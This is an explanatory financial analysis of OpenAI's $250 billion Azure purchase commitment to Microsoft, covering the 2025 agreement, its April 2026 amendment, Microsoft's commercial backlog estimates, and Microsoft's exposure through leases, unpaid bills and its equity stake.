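# OpenAI's $250 billion Azure purchase commitment to Microsoft

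## The October 2025 agreement and its later amendment

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft, its longtime investor and cloud supplier, announced a new agreement under which OpenAI contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. That is about 19 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, which Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put at $13.07 billion based on leaked audited accounts. Three months after the announcement, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its commercial backlog, the business revenue it has under contract but has not yet recognized. Microsoft therefore depended for much of its contracted revenue on one loss-making customer, of which it owned about a quarter.

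### The partnership before October 2025

The partnership dates from 2019, when Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. *Free Rent*, by McLaughlin and Holmes, reported that OpenAI agreed at the time to develop its products exclusively on Azure. Microsoft later invested more, and *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) gives the total as $13 billion. CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, a Polish article on Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026, says that Microsoft had committed $13 billion and had paid in $11.9 billion of it.

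Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider for several years. It later held a right of first refusal, meaning that when OpenAI needed new computing capacity, Microsoft could choose to supply it before OpenAI turned to anyone else.

OpenAI also pays Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, separate from its Azure bills. Press reports put the percentage at 20%, though neither company had confirmed it when *Leaked documents shed light into how much OpenAI pays Microsoft* (2025) appeared. Microsoft also passed on to OpenAI about 20% of its revenue from the Bing search engine and from Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells OpenAI's models to its own customers.

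The same article reports that Microsoft received $493.8 million from the revenue share in 2024 and $865.8 million in the first three quarters of 2025. The 2024 figure is only 13% of the $3.7 billion in revenue that Zitron found in OpenAI's audited accounts for that year, rather than the expected 20%. It may be net of what Microsoft paid back, or the 20% may apply to something narrower than total revenue.

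By 2025 OpenAI wanted to recapitalize by turning its investors' claims into shares of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Microsoft held some of the largest claims, so OpenAI probably could not have gone ahead without its support. The companies' announcement begins with that support, although it does not describe a formal veto. The attorneys general of Delaware and California also approved the plan. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* ranks the completed restructuring as OpenAI's most important gain, because it let recent investments from SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, and others proceed on schedule. Microsoft was therefore in a good position to ask for something in return.

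### What each company got

Microsoft came out of the recapitalization with a stake of roughly 27%, which OpenAI (2025), in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, valued at about $135 billion. Dividing $135 billion by 0.27 gives an implied value of about $500 billion for the whole company. The percentage is "as-converted" and "diluted", so it treats every security that could become a share as if it already had. Leaving out OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5%; the new investors' shares account for the difference. (Microsoft later recorded an accounting gain on that dilution.)

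The $135 billion valuation of Microsoft's stake was soon out of date. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion. A 27% stake would be worth about $197 billion at that valuation, before dilution by the new shares.

Microsoft also extended its rights to use OpenAI's models and products through 2032, which is important because its Copilot assistants run on those models. Its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods behind the models, expire in 2030 at the latest. The deal does not cover OpenAI's planned consumer hardware.

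OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business. The announcement puts both terms in the same sentence, and Microsoft seems to have given up the right in exchange for the commitment. Analysts at BNP Paribas, quoted by Axios, took a similar view. They said the commitment should calm investors who feared that Microsoft was letting rivals take hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. They guessed that OpenAI would use most of the capacity for inference, running finished models for users, rather than for training new ones.

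Microsoft arguably gave up less than it might appear, though the wording of the right was never public.

A right of first refusal doesn't guarantee sales. It has value only if the customer keeps needing more capacity and the supplier is willing to build it. OpenAI had by then committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending, far more than Microsoft would have wanted to finance, as Axios pointed out. Microsoft exchanged an option it could only partly use for a contracted volume of sales. But Jason Ader, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, warned that Azure would now have to compete for more of OpenAI's work.

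OpenAI got the recapitalization and the freedom to buy computing from any provider, which it soon used to sign with other clouds. It could also develop some products jointly with other companies, release open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) if they met certain capability criteria, and serve US national security customers from any cloud. However, except for those customers, Azure remained the only cloud for OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models.

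### The terms tied to AGI

Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely defined as AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until AGI, so Microsoft could lose a lot of money if OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI. The October agreement required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel did so, although it could spread the payments over a longer period.

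Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI by itself or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration of AGI, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which are limits based on the amount of computing involved. The companies did not publish figures for the thresholds but said they were much larger than the systems then used to train leading models.

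The announcement attaches no AGI condition to the Azure purchases.

### What is public about the $250 billion

The announcement of the October 2025 agreement covers the purchase commitment in half a sentence: "OpenAI has contracted to purchase an incremental $250B of Azure services". "Incremental" means on top of whatever OpenAI had already agreed to buy, so $250 billion is not OpenAI's total obligation to Azure. The announcement does not give the earlier amount. Sullivan & Cromwell's *OpenAI and Microsoft Reach Deal for Next Chapter of Landmark Partnership* (2025), a notice from the law firm that advised OpenAI, repeats the figure and the word "incremental" and adds no terms.

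The announcement leaves out:

- the schedule, including the year in which the purchases must be complete
- the prices, or how they change as chips get cheaper
- any minimum that OpenAI must buy each year
- what happens if OpenAI cancels or cannot pay

These omissions, which include the schedule, make it difficult to judge how large a burden the commitment is. Zitron found that OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft were $17.2 billion in 2025, and at that rate $250 billion would last more than 14 years. By the quarter that ended in September 2026, OpenAI was bringing Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), and at that rate it would last a little over six. Neither figure is an exact measure of Azure purchases, because Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI includes the revenue share, and some of the spending presumably counts against the older contracts. Still,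 because OpenAI is losing money, it matters a great deal whether the commitment runs for six years or fourteen.

Minimum payments matter for a similar reason. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US regulators, describes Azure revenue as coming mainly from services that customers pay for as they use them. Microsoft has a nearly guaranteed income if OpenAI must pay a fixed amount each year regardless of use, but it carries much more of the risk that demand falls short of expectations if OpenAI can delay purchases until it needs the capacity.

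Later reporting has not established whether OpenAI can cancel the commitment. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026), a mid-November 2026 tally of computing contracts, counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts for OpenAI. The supplier filings and company announcements it draws on do not establish whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of that total. AIStockWire notes that this missing information is not evidence that OpenAI can cancel.

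Unlike OpenAI, the rival lab Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published documents for a share offering. AIStockWire used them to mark $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable. These include a deal with Microsoft under which Anthropic owes a minimum whether or not it uses the computing. Anthropic can still end the deal if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, or drop certain portions that Microsoft does not deliver. OpenAI's contract may well contain similar clauses, but outsiders cannot check. OpenAI confidentially submitted paperwork for its own share offering in June 2026 (Mawson, 2026, *OpenAI’s trillion-dollar question*), but in mid-November it still had no public filing.

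### The amendment of April 2026

The companies changed the October agreement after six months, after tension over OpenAI's dealings with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and its cloud arm became the exclusive outside distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share* cites a Financial Times report from March that Microsoft had considered suing OpenAI and Amazon for breach of its exclusive cloud partnership. Microsoft did not sue, and on April 27 OpenAI (2026) announced new terms in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*.

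| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can offer its products | API on Azure only, with an exception for national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
| Revenue share from Microsoft to OpenAI | Reportedly about 20% of Bing and Azure OpenAI revenue | None |
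| Revenue share from OpenAI to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| $250 billion of Azure purchases | Announced | No mention |

Azure's biggest loss is exclusivity. Businesses could already buy API access directly from OpenAI, but the API had to run on Azure except for national security customers. Rival clouds such as Amazon's and Google's could not offer it before the amendment, but now they can. Foley thought Microsoft was mostly giving formal approval to what was already happening. Microsoft remains OpenAI's "primary cloud partner", but the announcement does not tie that phrase to any share of spending. OpenAI's promise to ship first on Azure also has an exception for cases where Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what a product needs. Read literally, the exception requires both conditions, but Foley paraphrases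 it as unable or unwilling, which would be much easier for OpenAI to meet.

Under the new revenue share, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, so a declaration of AGI would no longer end them. In exchange, Microsoft accepted a cap on the total. The companies did not publish the amount, but The Information reported that OpenAI would save $97 billion through 2030, out of as much as $135 billion it might otherwise have paid. (The match with the value of Microsoft's stake is a coincidence.) These figures suggest a cap of about $38 billion. The $135 billion assumed that OpenAI would meet its long-term goals of about $675 billion in total revenue. At a 20% share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue, so the cap costs Microsoft money only if OpenAI's revenue exceeds that amount.

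The expert panel's status is less clear. It no longer affects the revenue share, but under the October agreement, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research would also end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The April announcement does not address those rights.

Analysts differed on what the amendment meant for Microsoft. David Berry of Directions on Microsoft, the research firm where Foley works, said that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic. This fits Microsoft's products and licenses but is harder to apply to the Azure contract, where its exposure depends on a commitment to which the amendment made no public change.

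### Does the $250 billion still stand?

The $250 billion commitment probably survived the April amendment, but the evidence is indirect. The April announcement lists changes to the partnership, and Microsoft's investors would likely have heard if the companies had cut a purchase of this size. Sullivan & Cromwell described its work as advising on "the partnership and Azure compute transactions", which hints that the Azure purchase is under a separate contract. If so, the companies could change the partnership without changing the purchase.

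Later accounts treat the commitment as still in force. After Microsoft's annual report came out, CentrumXP mentioned the $250 billion alongside the April change, and AIStockWire still listed the commitment in November 2026. However, AIStockWire traces its entry to the October 2025 restructuring, so the listing is weak evidence that the terms are unchanged. A company can also quietly renegotiate a contract's timing without changing the total, and outsiders could not easily tell because no schedule has been published.

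## How the purchase commitment entered Microsoft's backlog

The $250 billion first entered Microsoft's accounts in the quarter that ended in December 2025, as part of its commercial backlog. This backlog, formally called "commercial remaining performance obligation", is the value of what Microsoft has promised to customers but not yet delivered. Microsoft doesn't publish a schedule for OpenAI's purchases, but its backlog figures give some clues to their size and timing.

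### From contract to revenue

Suppose a customer signs a contract to buy $10 billion of Azure services over five years. Microsoft hasn't earned anything yet, so it records no revenue, but it adds $10 billion to its backlog. If the customer uses $1 billion of services in the first year, Microsoft recognizes $1 billion of revenue and the backlog falls by $1 billion. The backlog rises again only when this customer or another one makes a new commitment.

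Payments follow a separate timetable from the backlog, and Microsoft bills for some services in advance. It records those bills as unearned revenue, which counts toward the backlog. Microsoft's *Form 10-Q*, its quarterly report for December 2025, gives a total backlog of $631 billion, including $54 billion of unearned revenue. Microsoft therefore had not yet billed about $577 billion, or 91% of the total. The commercial backlog, which excludes consumers, was $625 billion.

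Backlog isn't profit either, because Microsoft has to buy chips, build or lease data centers and pay for electricity to deliver the services. Its cloud business as a whole kept 67 cents of each dollar of revenue after direct costs that quarter, but Microsoft doesn't publish a margin for OpenAI's purchases.

The backlog figure is partly an estimate. In the quarterly report, Microsoft warns that calculating it can involve "significant judgments", including about the "potential renegotiation of commitments". On its January 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) described the commercial backlog as "net of reserves", which probably means that the company subtracts an amount for commitments that customers may not fulfill. It did not say how large the reserves are.

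US accounting rules generally exclude from backlog optional purchases and any period of a contract that the customer could cancel without a substantial penalty. Microsoft therefore presumably regards most of OpenAI's commitment as binding. The commitment's inclusion in backlog is some of the better public evidence on whether OpenAI can cancel, but it doesn't show how large a penalty OpenAI would face or whether Microsoft would enforce one against a company it partly owns.

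### The backlog from September 2025 to September 2026

Microsoft's commercial backlog was $392 billion at the end of September 2025, four weeks before the company announced the OpenAI agreement. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reports that when Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, was asked how much the backlog depended on a few customers, she said it "covers customers of all sizes" who intended to use what they had bought fairly soon.

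| End of | Commercial backlog | Growth over a year | Weighted average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $392 billion | 51% | About 2 years |
| December 2025 | $625 billion | 110% | About 2.5 years |
| March 2026 | $627 billion | 99% | About 2.5 years |
| June 2026 | $678 billion | 84% | 2.3 years |
| September 2026 | $677 billion | 73% | 2.3 years |

Microsoft's *Investor Metrics* has the totals through June 2026. Hood gave the September 2026 total on the October earnings call, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* lists the same number.

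About four-fifths of the growth came in the December quarter, when commercial bookings (the value of contracts signed in a period) rose 230% from a year earlier. Hood attributed this to OpenAI's commitment, a smaller one from Anthropic and healthy growth in ordinary sales. The average contract length also rose by half a year, because the Azure contracts run longer than most of Microsoft's software subscriptions.

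The backlog is a poor measure of current sales. No customer accounted for more than 10% of Microsoft's revenue in the second half of 2025, although by then OpenAI made up almost half of its backlog.

### Working through the 45%

On the January call, Hood said that approximately 45% of the commercial backlog came from OpenAI and that the remainder had grown 28% over the year. Microsoft's *Investor Metrics* for that quarter gives a total of $298 billion for December 2024. These numbers are enough to estimate OpenAI's part at both dates:

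- OpenAI, December 2025: 45% of $625 billion is about $281 billion.
- All other customers, December 2025: $625 billion minus $281 billion is about $344 billion.
- All other customers, December 2024: $344 billion divided by 1.28 is about $269 billion.
- OpenAI, December 2024: $298 billion minus $269 billion is about $29 billion.

OpenAI's backlog at Microsoft thus grew almost tenfold in a year.

The last figure is the least reliable because it is a small difference between two large numbers. If Hood rounded both percentages to the nearest whole point, OpenAI's part was between $25 billion and $34 billion in December 2024 and between $278 billion and $285 billion in December 2025.

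"Approximately 45%" could also be less precise than that. When Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, asked about the exposure to OpenAI, Hood focused on the other 55%, which she put at "roughly $350 billion". That rounder number would put OpenAI's backlog in December 2024 at only about $25 billion. If she rounded the 45% to the nearest five percentage points, the backlog could have been from $17 billion to $42 billion.

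### Why the figure is $281 billion and not $250 billion

The backlog also includes OpenAI's older Azure contracts. The difference between $281 billion and $250 billion is $31 billion, close to the $29 billion that OpenAI seems to have had in the backlog a year earlier. Microsoft may have added the full $250 billion to an unchanged amount of older contracts, but the similar figures don't prove it.

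That is probably too simple, because the older backlog changed during 2025. OpenAI used some of the services it had already contracted to buy, and Hood mentioned that OpenAI had signed more contracts in the March quarter.

Microsoft's total backlog rose by $233 billion in the December quarter, less than OpenAI's new $250 billion commitment alone. This is partly because Microsoft removes services from the backlog as it delivers them. It expected to recognize about 25% of the backlog, or $156 billion, as revenue over the following 12 months, an average of $39 billion a quarter. If a similar amount left the backlog in the December quarter, new contracts must have added about $270 billion. Subtracting OpenAI's $250 billion leaves about $20 billion for Anthropic and every other customer that signed or renewed. That seems low, because the backlog from customers other than OpenAI grew 28% over the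 year, so they must usually sign for more than they use.

Microsoft may have counted less than the full $250 billion, with reserves accounting for the difference, though the calculation is too rough to prove this. But the $281 billion is best read as Microsoft's estimate of what it will earn from all its contracts with OpenAI, not their face value.

### How quickly OpenAI might spend it

UBS analysts estimated that OpenAI would spend the $250 billion over seven to eight years, or roughly $30–35 billion a year. Microsoft's figures for the timing of its backlog combine all customers, so they can be used to test this estimate but not to confirm it.

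Microsoft expected to recognize $156 billion of its backlog within 12 months of December 2025. Hood said that this portion had grown 39%, so it was about $112 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's share can be estimated by assuming that other customers' share grew 28%, in line with their total backlog. If none of the earlier $112 billion was OpenAI's, OpenAI accounted for about $12 billion of the new figure. If $20 billion was OpenAI's, it accounted for about $38 billion. UBS's annual figure falls within this range, but so would a much slower start.

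The average duration of 2.5 years is harder to interpret, because Microsoft doesn't explain exactly what it measures. If it means the time left until contracts end, UBS must be wrong, because OpenAI's 45% of the backlog, at seven years or more, would by itself bring the average above three years.

UBS's estimate is plausible if it means the average wait until Microsoft recognizes the revenue. Purchases spread evenly over seven to eight years have an average wait of 3.5 to 4 years. The rest of the backlog would then need to average about 1.3 to 1.7 years. A new three-year contract, delivered evenly, averages 1.5 years, and Hood said that many of Microsoft's software contracts last three years. But the whole backlog averaged about two years before the OpenAI commitment. If the rest of the backlog still averaged two years, OpenAI's part would average only 3.1 years, which corresponds to about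 six years of even spending.

Hood's comments about chips offer some support for a long schedule. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, asked why investors should be comfortable with contracts averaging 2.5 years when Microsoft spreads the cost of its servers over six. Hood replied that the average was misleading because it mixed short software contracts with longer Azure ones. She said Microsoft had sold the capacity of many of its new AI chips for their entire useful life, including in contracts with some of its largest customers. She didn't say that this applied to all of OpenAI's purchases. If it does, and Microsoft installs the chips over a couple of years, the purchases would last about eight years.

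Even if UBS has the length right, OpenAI is unlikely to spend the same amount each year. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, as The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* reported, and then $10 billion in the September quarter. The first figure is below UBS's annual range, and the second, equivalent to $40 billion a year, is above it. Both include revenue from outside the $250 billion commitment.

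The share of its backlog that Microsoft expected to recognize as revenue within 12 months had risen to about 30%, or roughly $203 billion, by June 2026. OpenAI's approaching purchases may explain some of the increase, but many customers renew in the June quarter, usually on shorter contracts.

### OpenAI's share after January 2026

Microsoft has not updated the 45% figure on any of its three later earnings calls. In April, it said only that its backlog excluding OpenAI had grown 26% over the year. In July, Microsoft (2026) gave the equivalent figure as 25%. Hood added that all of the growth since March had come from customers "outside of frontier model companies", which presumably excludes both OpenAI and Anthropic.

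In July, trade journalists inferred from Hood's remarks that OpenAI's share of the backlog had fallen to about one third. She didn't give that number, and it is probably too low.

One way to estimate OpenAI's share of the backlog at a third is to increase the June 2025 total of $368 billion by 25%, which gives $460 billion for other customers. This leaves $218 billion for OpenAI, or 32% of the $678 billion total. But the calculation assumes that OpenAI had no backlog in June 2025, although it had signed large Azure contracts before then. If $30 billion of the $368 billion was OpenAI's, the other customers' share would have grown from $338 billion to about $423 billion, leaving about $255 billion, or 38%, for OpenAI.

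OpenAI's spending suggests a similar share. For its share to fall to a third, its backlog would have had to drop from $281 billion in December to $226 billion in June, a $55 billion decline in six months. Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $24.1 billion for the entire fiscal year, less than half of that decline. Even if OpenAI had spent all $24.1 billion in those six months, and all of it had come out of the backlog, about $257 billion would have remained, again 38% of the total. If OpenAI had used none of its backlog, its share would still have fallen to 41% because the total grew. A share of one third would therefore require Microsoft to have cut the commitment or greatly increased its reserves against it, and Hood mentioned neither.

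Microsoft disclosed even less on the October call. Hood said the backlog was $677 billion and would have fallen further, as it usually does in the September quarter, without a "large Azure commitment". She did not name the customer or give a growth rate excluding OpenAI when she discussed the backlog. OpenAI's share of the backlog was probably still between 36% and 40% if another customer made the new commitment, allowing for up to $10 billion of revenue during the quarter, and would be higher if OpenAI made it.

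## What Microsoft stands to lose if OpenAI buys less

If OpenAI buys less than it promised, Microsoft would lose revenue and could also have underused data centers, unpaid bills and a less valuable stake in OpenAI. Microsoft could offset part of these losses by selling the capacity to someone else. Its shares fell more than 10% on January 29, 2026, the day after it disclosed how much of its backlog came from OpenAI. Capacity's *Microsoft’s $360bn fallout* (2026) put the loss in market value at about $360 billion.

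### Why the shares fell in January 2026

Microsoft's revenue and adjusted profit both beat Wall Street's forecasts, but SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s stock declines after Azure cloud growth dips below 40%* (2026) reported that the shares dropped more than 5% in after-hours trading. Analysts at Morgan Stanley, cited in *Why Microsoft's Stock Is Tumbling Thursday* (2026), said Azure's growth had narrowly beaten Microsoft's guidance but was slower than many investors had expected.

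Microsoft's capital expenditure (capex) also rose 66% from a year earlier, to $37.5 billion in the quarter (Roytburg, 2026, *Microsoft’s $440 billion wipeout, and investors angry about OpenAI’s debt, explained*). Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told GMX that the market "wanted less capex and faster AI monetisation".

Brent Thill, the Jefferies analyst who had asked about OpenAI on the earnings call, said on CNBC that the 45% figure underscored worries that Microsoft relied too much on one customer and that OpenAI might be unable to pay the hundreds of billions of dollars it had promised its suppliers. Jefferies still expected Microsoft's shares to rise. In his blog post *$281b From One Customer*, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) also listed dependence on OpenAI as a reason for the fall, along with accelerating capital spending.

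Investors already had an example of the risk in Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI. Oracle's shares had lost half their value since September 2025, and Roytburg reported that some of its projects had slipped to 2028.

Concern about Microsoft's reliance on OpenAI probably can't explain the whole $360 billion fall in Microsoft's market value. Microsoft's entire backlog from OpenAI was about $281 billion, to be earned over several years, and only part of that would have been profit. Even if investors had decided that OpenAI would never pay any of it, a fall that large would have been an overreaction, unless they also took it as a bad sign for AI demand in general.

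Microsoft's shares also rose after later results, although OpenAI still made up well over a third of the backlog. They rose 9% in July, which SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) linked to Azure's growth and steady capital spending. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reported another rise in October. Investors seem to have cared more about how fast Azure was growing than about who was buying, but the two became harder to separate as OpenAI's purchases grew.

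### The rest of the backlog

Hood replied to Thill mainly by pointing to the 28% growth in the backlog from customers other than OpenAI. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who thought Microsoft's ordinary business had stalled, but it doesn't reduce the amount Microsoft would lose if OpenAI failed to pay.

The 28% growth also includes Anthropic, which agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, while Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. If Microsoft counted the full $30 billion, the backlog from customers other than OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 17%, from about $269 billion to $314 billion. The 25% growth that Hood reported in July also includes Anthropic's commitment, which was in the June 2026 total but not in the earlier total.

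Anthropic offers Microsoft some protection against trouble at OpenAI. If OpenAI buys less because it is losing customers to Anthropic, Anthropic may need more computing power. But a general slump in demand for AI would hurt both labs.

The $51 billion growth in the backlog between March and June 2026 is better evidence for Microsoft's position, because Hood attributed none of it to the frontier model companies. Some of the growth was seasonal, but it shows that other customers were still making large commitments.

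### How much Microsoft depends on OpenAI now

Microsoft received $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in fiscal 2026. It had to disclose this figure in its annual report because it owns enough of OpenAI for accounting rules to treat the two as related parties.

| Measure | From OpenAI | Microsoft's total | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, year to June 2026 | $24.1 billion | $331.8 billion | 7% |
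| Revenue, September 2026 quarter | $10 billion | $92.3 billion | 11% |
| Azure revenue, September 2026 quarter | Up to $10 billion | $33.2 billion | Up to 30% |
| Commercial backlog, December 2025 | About $281 billion | $625 billion | About 45% |

Microsoft stated in its annual report that no customer accounted for more than 10% of its fiscal 2026 revenue, so it could lose OpenAI and still have at least 90% of that revenue. But OpenAI's share passed 10% in the September quarter, when, as Bishop pointed out, it brought in more than Xbox, than search and advertising, or than Windows licensing and Surface devices. If OpenAI's share stays above 10% through June 2027, Microsoft won't be able to repeat the statement in its next annual report.

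OpenAI matters more to Azure than to Microsoft as a whole, and more to Azure's growth than to its size. Microsoft first reported Azure's quarterly revenue in October 2026, and Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, gives the figures needed for a rough estimate:

- Growth of 48% to $33.2 billion means that Azure's revenue was about $22.4 billion a year earlier, so it rose by $10.8 billion.
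- OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft in 2025, according to the leaked accounts that Zitron obtained, averaged $4.3 billion a quarter. If Microsoft received that much in the September 2025 quarter, its revenue from OpenAI rose by $5.7 billion, about half of Azure's growth.
- Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI averaged $6 billion a quarter in fiscal 2026. If it was already that high in the September 2025 quarter, which is unlikely because that was the first quarter of the fiscal year, the increase was $4 billion, or 37% of Azure's growth.

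Without OpenAI, Azure would have grown by between 28% and 41%, rather than 48%. This assumes that all revenue from OpenAI counts as Azure revenue. Some of the revenue share may not, in which case OpenAI's contribution was smaller. Still, investors punished Microsoft in January when Azure's growth slipped just below 40%, so a pause in OpenAI's purchases could badly hurt the share price long before it much reduced total revenue.

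### The 70% estimate

After the annual report came out, *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported a much higher estimate of Microsoft's dependence, from an analysis of Microsoft's filings that attributed about 70% of the company's AI revenue to OpenAI.

The 70% estimate appears to come from dividing the $24.1 billion by an estimate of Microsoft's total AI revenue, which would have to be about $34 billion.

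The $34 billion estimate of AI revenue is the weakest part of the calculation because Microsoft's annual report divides revenue among products such as LinkedIn, Xbox and server products, with no category for AI. Anyone making the estimate has to decide how much of a Microsoft 365 subscription that includes Copilot counts as AI revenue, and whether to count the ordinary storage that an AI company rents. Adding $10 billion of Copilot revenue to the total would reduce OpenAI's share to 54%.

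The $24.1 billion is also an imperfect measure. It includes the revenue share, which isn't a payment for computing, and presumably some Azure spending on routine work that has little to do with AI.

The estimate is probably right that OpenAI supplied most of Microsoft's AI revenue in fiscal 2026, but its exact percentage isn't very reliable. OpenAI's share would be below half only if other customers bought more than $24.1 billion of AI services.

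### Leases and data centers

If OpenAI bought less, Microsoft mostly couldn't cut its costs at the same time, because it has to commit to data centers years before it can use them.

At the end of 2025, Microsoft had signed $155.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, primarily for data centers. By June 2026, according to Microsoft's annual report, that had more than doubled to $329.1 billion. These leases start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033 and last for up to 20 years, though some depend on conditions that the other parties have yet to meet. Microsoft also owed $114 billion on leases already running and had made $194 billion of purchase commitments, mostly related to data centers. For comparison, its operations generated $183 billion of cash in fiscal 2026.

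Microsoft doesn't disclose how much of its leased capacity it intends for OpenAI. If UBS is right that OpenAI will spend its $250 billion over seven to eight years, a 20-year lease will continue for more than a decade after the purchases end. Microsoft will then need other customers for that capacity, even if OpenAI meets its full commitment.

Chips are a shorter commitment. Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that about half of Microsoft's $34.9 billion of capital expenditure in the September 2025 quarter went on processors, and the other half on assets that should last 15 years or more. Microsoft spreads the cost of servers over two to six years, so it could reduce its spending on new ones fairly quickly if demand fell. The pace of spending already varies from Microsoft's plans. In the September 2026 quarter it spent $45.2 billion, after forecasting more than $50 billion.

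In its annual report, Microsoft warns that overestimating demand could leave it with underused infrastructure and force it to write down assets. It adds that some of its AI partners are "significant customers of Azure" and that the consumption it expects from them "may not materialize". Microsoft doesn't name OpenAI in that passage, but few other companies fit the description. The warning shows that Microsoft doesn't treat a signed commitment as guaranteed revenue, though it isn't evidence that Microsoft expects a shortfall. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in these reports, partly for legal protection.

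### Could Microsoft sell the capacity to someone else?

Microsoft has responded to worries about empty data centers by saying it has too little capacity. Hood said in January that shortages were holding back Azure's growth, and Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft expected them to last until at least the end of June. If OpenAI had suddenly stopped buying in early 2026, Microsoft could probably have sold much of the freed capacity to waiting customers.

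Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has also argued that the company builds "fungible" data centers, which it can switch between customers and kinds of work. On the October 2025 earnings call, a day after Microsoft and OpenAI announced their agreement, he said Microsoft had turned down some business because the demand was all for one type of service. CRN quoted him as calling this "not a long-term business we want to be in". Microsoft can also use spare chips itself, for Copilot or its own research.

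How well these replies hold up depends on why OpenAI buys less.

If OpenAI moved its work to Amazon or Oracle, or lost users to Anthropic and Google, people would still use about as much AI, and someone would need computing power to run it. Microsoft would have a good chance of finding new customers, although they might pay less than OpenAI agreed to.

Microsoft would find it much harder to replace OpenAI's business if OpenAI bought less because demand for AI was lower than expected or because investors stopped funding AI companies. Other AI customers would be cutting back at the same time, and rival clouds would also have spare chips to sell. Microsoft's old chips would be worth less, and they have a limited number of other uses. OpenAI would also be most likely to miss its payments in this situation.

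The evidence from late 2026 favors Microsoft for now. Azure's growth accelerated, and the company signed another large Azure commitment in the September quarter. But a shortage in 2026 is weak evidence of demand in 2033, when the last of the leases Microsoft has already signed will begin.

### Unpaid bills

OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026. By the end of September the amount had risen to $7.2 billion, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), a German article on the quarterly results.

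The $7.2 billion that OpenAI owes Microsoft is roughly what one would expect from a customer that pays on time and buys more each quarter. Microsoft received $10 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the September quarter, so the amount owed is about 66 days' worth. Microsoft generally asks customers to pay within 30 to 60 days, and it may take a few weeks to send the bill.

Unpaid bills are among the smaller risks to Microsoft. The $7.2 billion OpenAI owes is about 16% of one quarter's operating income, and Microsoft could stop supplying OpenAI before the debt grew much larger. However, Microsoft has little set aside if OpenAI fails to pay, since its allowance for bad debts from all customers was only $729 million at the end of December 2025.

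### The stake in OpenAI

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion when OpenAI recapitalized, and more at the valuation in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. By June 2026, new investment had diluted the stake from about 27% to about 25%.

Microsoft is more exposed than a typical supplier because it also owns a stake in OpenAI. If OpenAI runs into trouble, Microsoft loses sales and its stake loses value. The stake's paper value could fall by more than several years of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI at the current rate.

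Very little of any fall in the value of Microsoft's OpenAI stake would appear in its profits. Microsoft uses the equity method, so it records its share of OpenAI's gains and losses rather than the market value of its shares. At the end of June 2026, it carried all its equity-method investments at a combined $12.0 billion. If OpenAI collapsed completely, Microsoft could therefore record a loss of no more than about $12 billion on the stake, while its shareholders would lose an asset worth more than ten times as much.

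### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that spends money on the supplier's products. The supplier's sales can then look like evidence of demand even though the supplier is paying for them itself. Roytburg reported in January 2026 that investors were increasingly critical of such deals in the AI industry.

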